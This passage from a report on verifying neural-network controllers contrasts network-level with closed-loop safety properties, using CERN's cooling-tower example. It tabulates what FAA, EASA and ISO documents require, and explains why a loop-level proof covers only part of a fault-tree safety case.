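Fink and colleagues find more help in newer documents from other fields: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, and the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI and functional safety. All recommend formal methods for high-risk systems. They also describe how to reach a precise specification. A safety engineer first states the hazard, a control engineer turns it into limits on the plant, and a specialist in formal methods writes those limits in a form that a verification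 program accepts. The three often have to repeat the process several times, partly because their fields use different terms.

The review separates static properties from feedback-loop properties, which correspond to network-level and loop-level properties. Its example of a safety requirement, "The temperature must never go above 60°C", is a loop-level property when applied to a controller. Yet CERN's own verification work shows how easily people end up checking network-level properties instead. An earlier team there studied a network that copies a model predictive controller for a cooling tower of the Large Hadron Collider. Among other properties, the team checked whether the network can ever choose a fan speed in a given range. The verifier tries to prove that no input leads to such a speed, and any counterexample shows that the speed is possible. This can reveal a fan setting that the network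 never uses, but it does not show that the water stays cool.

The tools partly explain this. Fink and colleagues report that programs that check static properties have handled networks with tens of thousands of ReLU neurons. They rate methods that compute reachable sets over several steps or use certificates as less scalable, and general model checking as the least scalable. They conclude that no single method covers every use.

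### Whether any rule requires a proof about the loop

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| FAA rules for aircraft equipment | Binding | Intended function and no unacceptable hazard, by any accepted method |
| EASA's special condition of 2022 | Binding on the projects to which EASA applies it | Every applicable objective of the first concept paper |
| NPA 2025-07 | Proposed | AI assurance, attention to human factors and an ethics assessment |
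| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Learning assurance extended to reinforcement learning and Level 3 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft industry standard | A controlled process for data, training and verification |
| IEC 61511 | Published standard | Nothing specific to networks |
| ISO/PAS 8800, ISO/IEC 24029, ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published guidance | Formal methods recommended for high-risk systems |

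Neither the FAA's rules nor EASA's outline of its framework requires a proof about the closed loop for approval. The ISO documents come closest, but they only recommend formal methods, and a developer could follow that recommendation by proving a property of the network alone. Regulators accept a mix of tests, simulation, analysis, monitoring and operating experience, and the mix depends on the risk.

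Requiring such a proof from everyone would exclude every controller that reads a camera and reward developers for choosing a convenient model of the plant. The case for requiring some analysis of the control loop is stronger. When engineers cannot trace a network's contents to requirements, the most natural check is whether the whole system's behaviour meets them. EASA requires a link to the safety assessment, which leaves room for this kind of analysis.

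A loop-level proof would still supply only part of the evidence needed for the one-in-a-billion requirement. Engineers usually support that figure with a *fault tree*, a diagram that combines the probabilities of all the failures that could lead to a crash. A proof that the modelled loop never reaches a forbidden state would remove one branch, in which every part works as designed and the network still gives a fatal command. The branches for a failed sensor, a broken actuator or a wrong model of the aircraft would each still need separate evidence.
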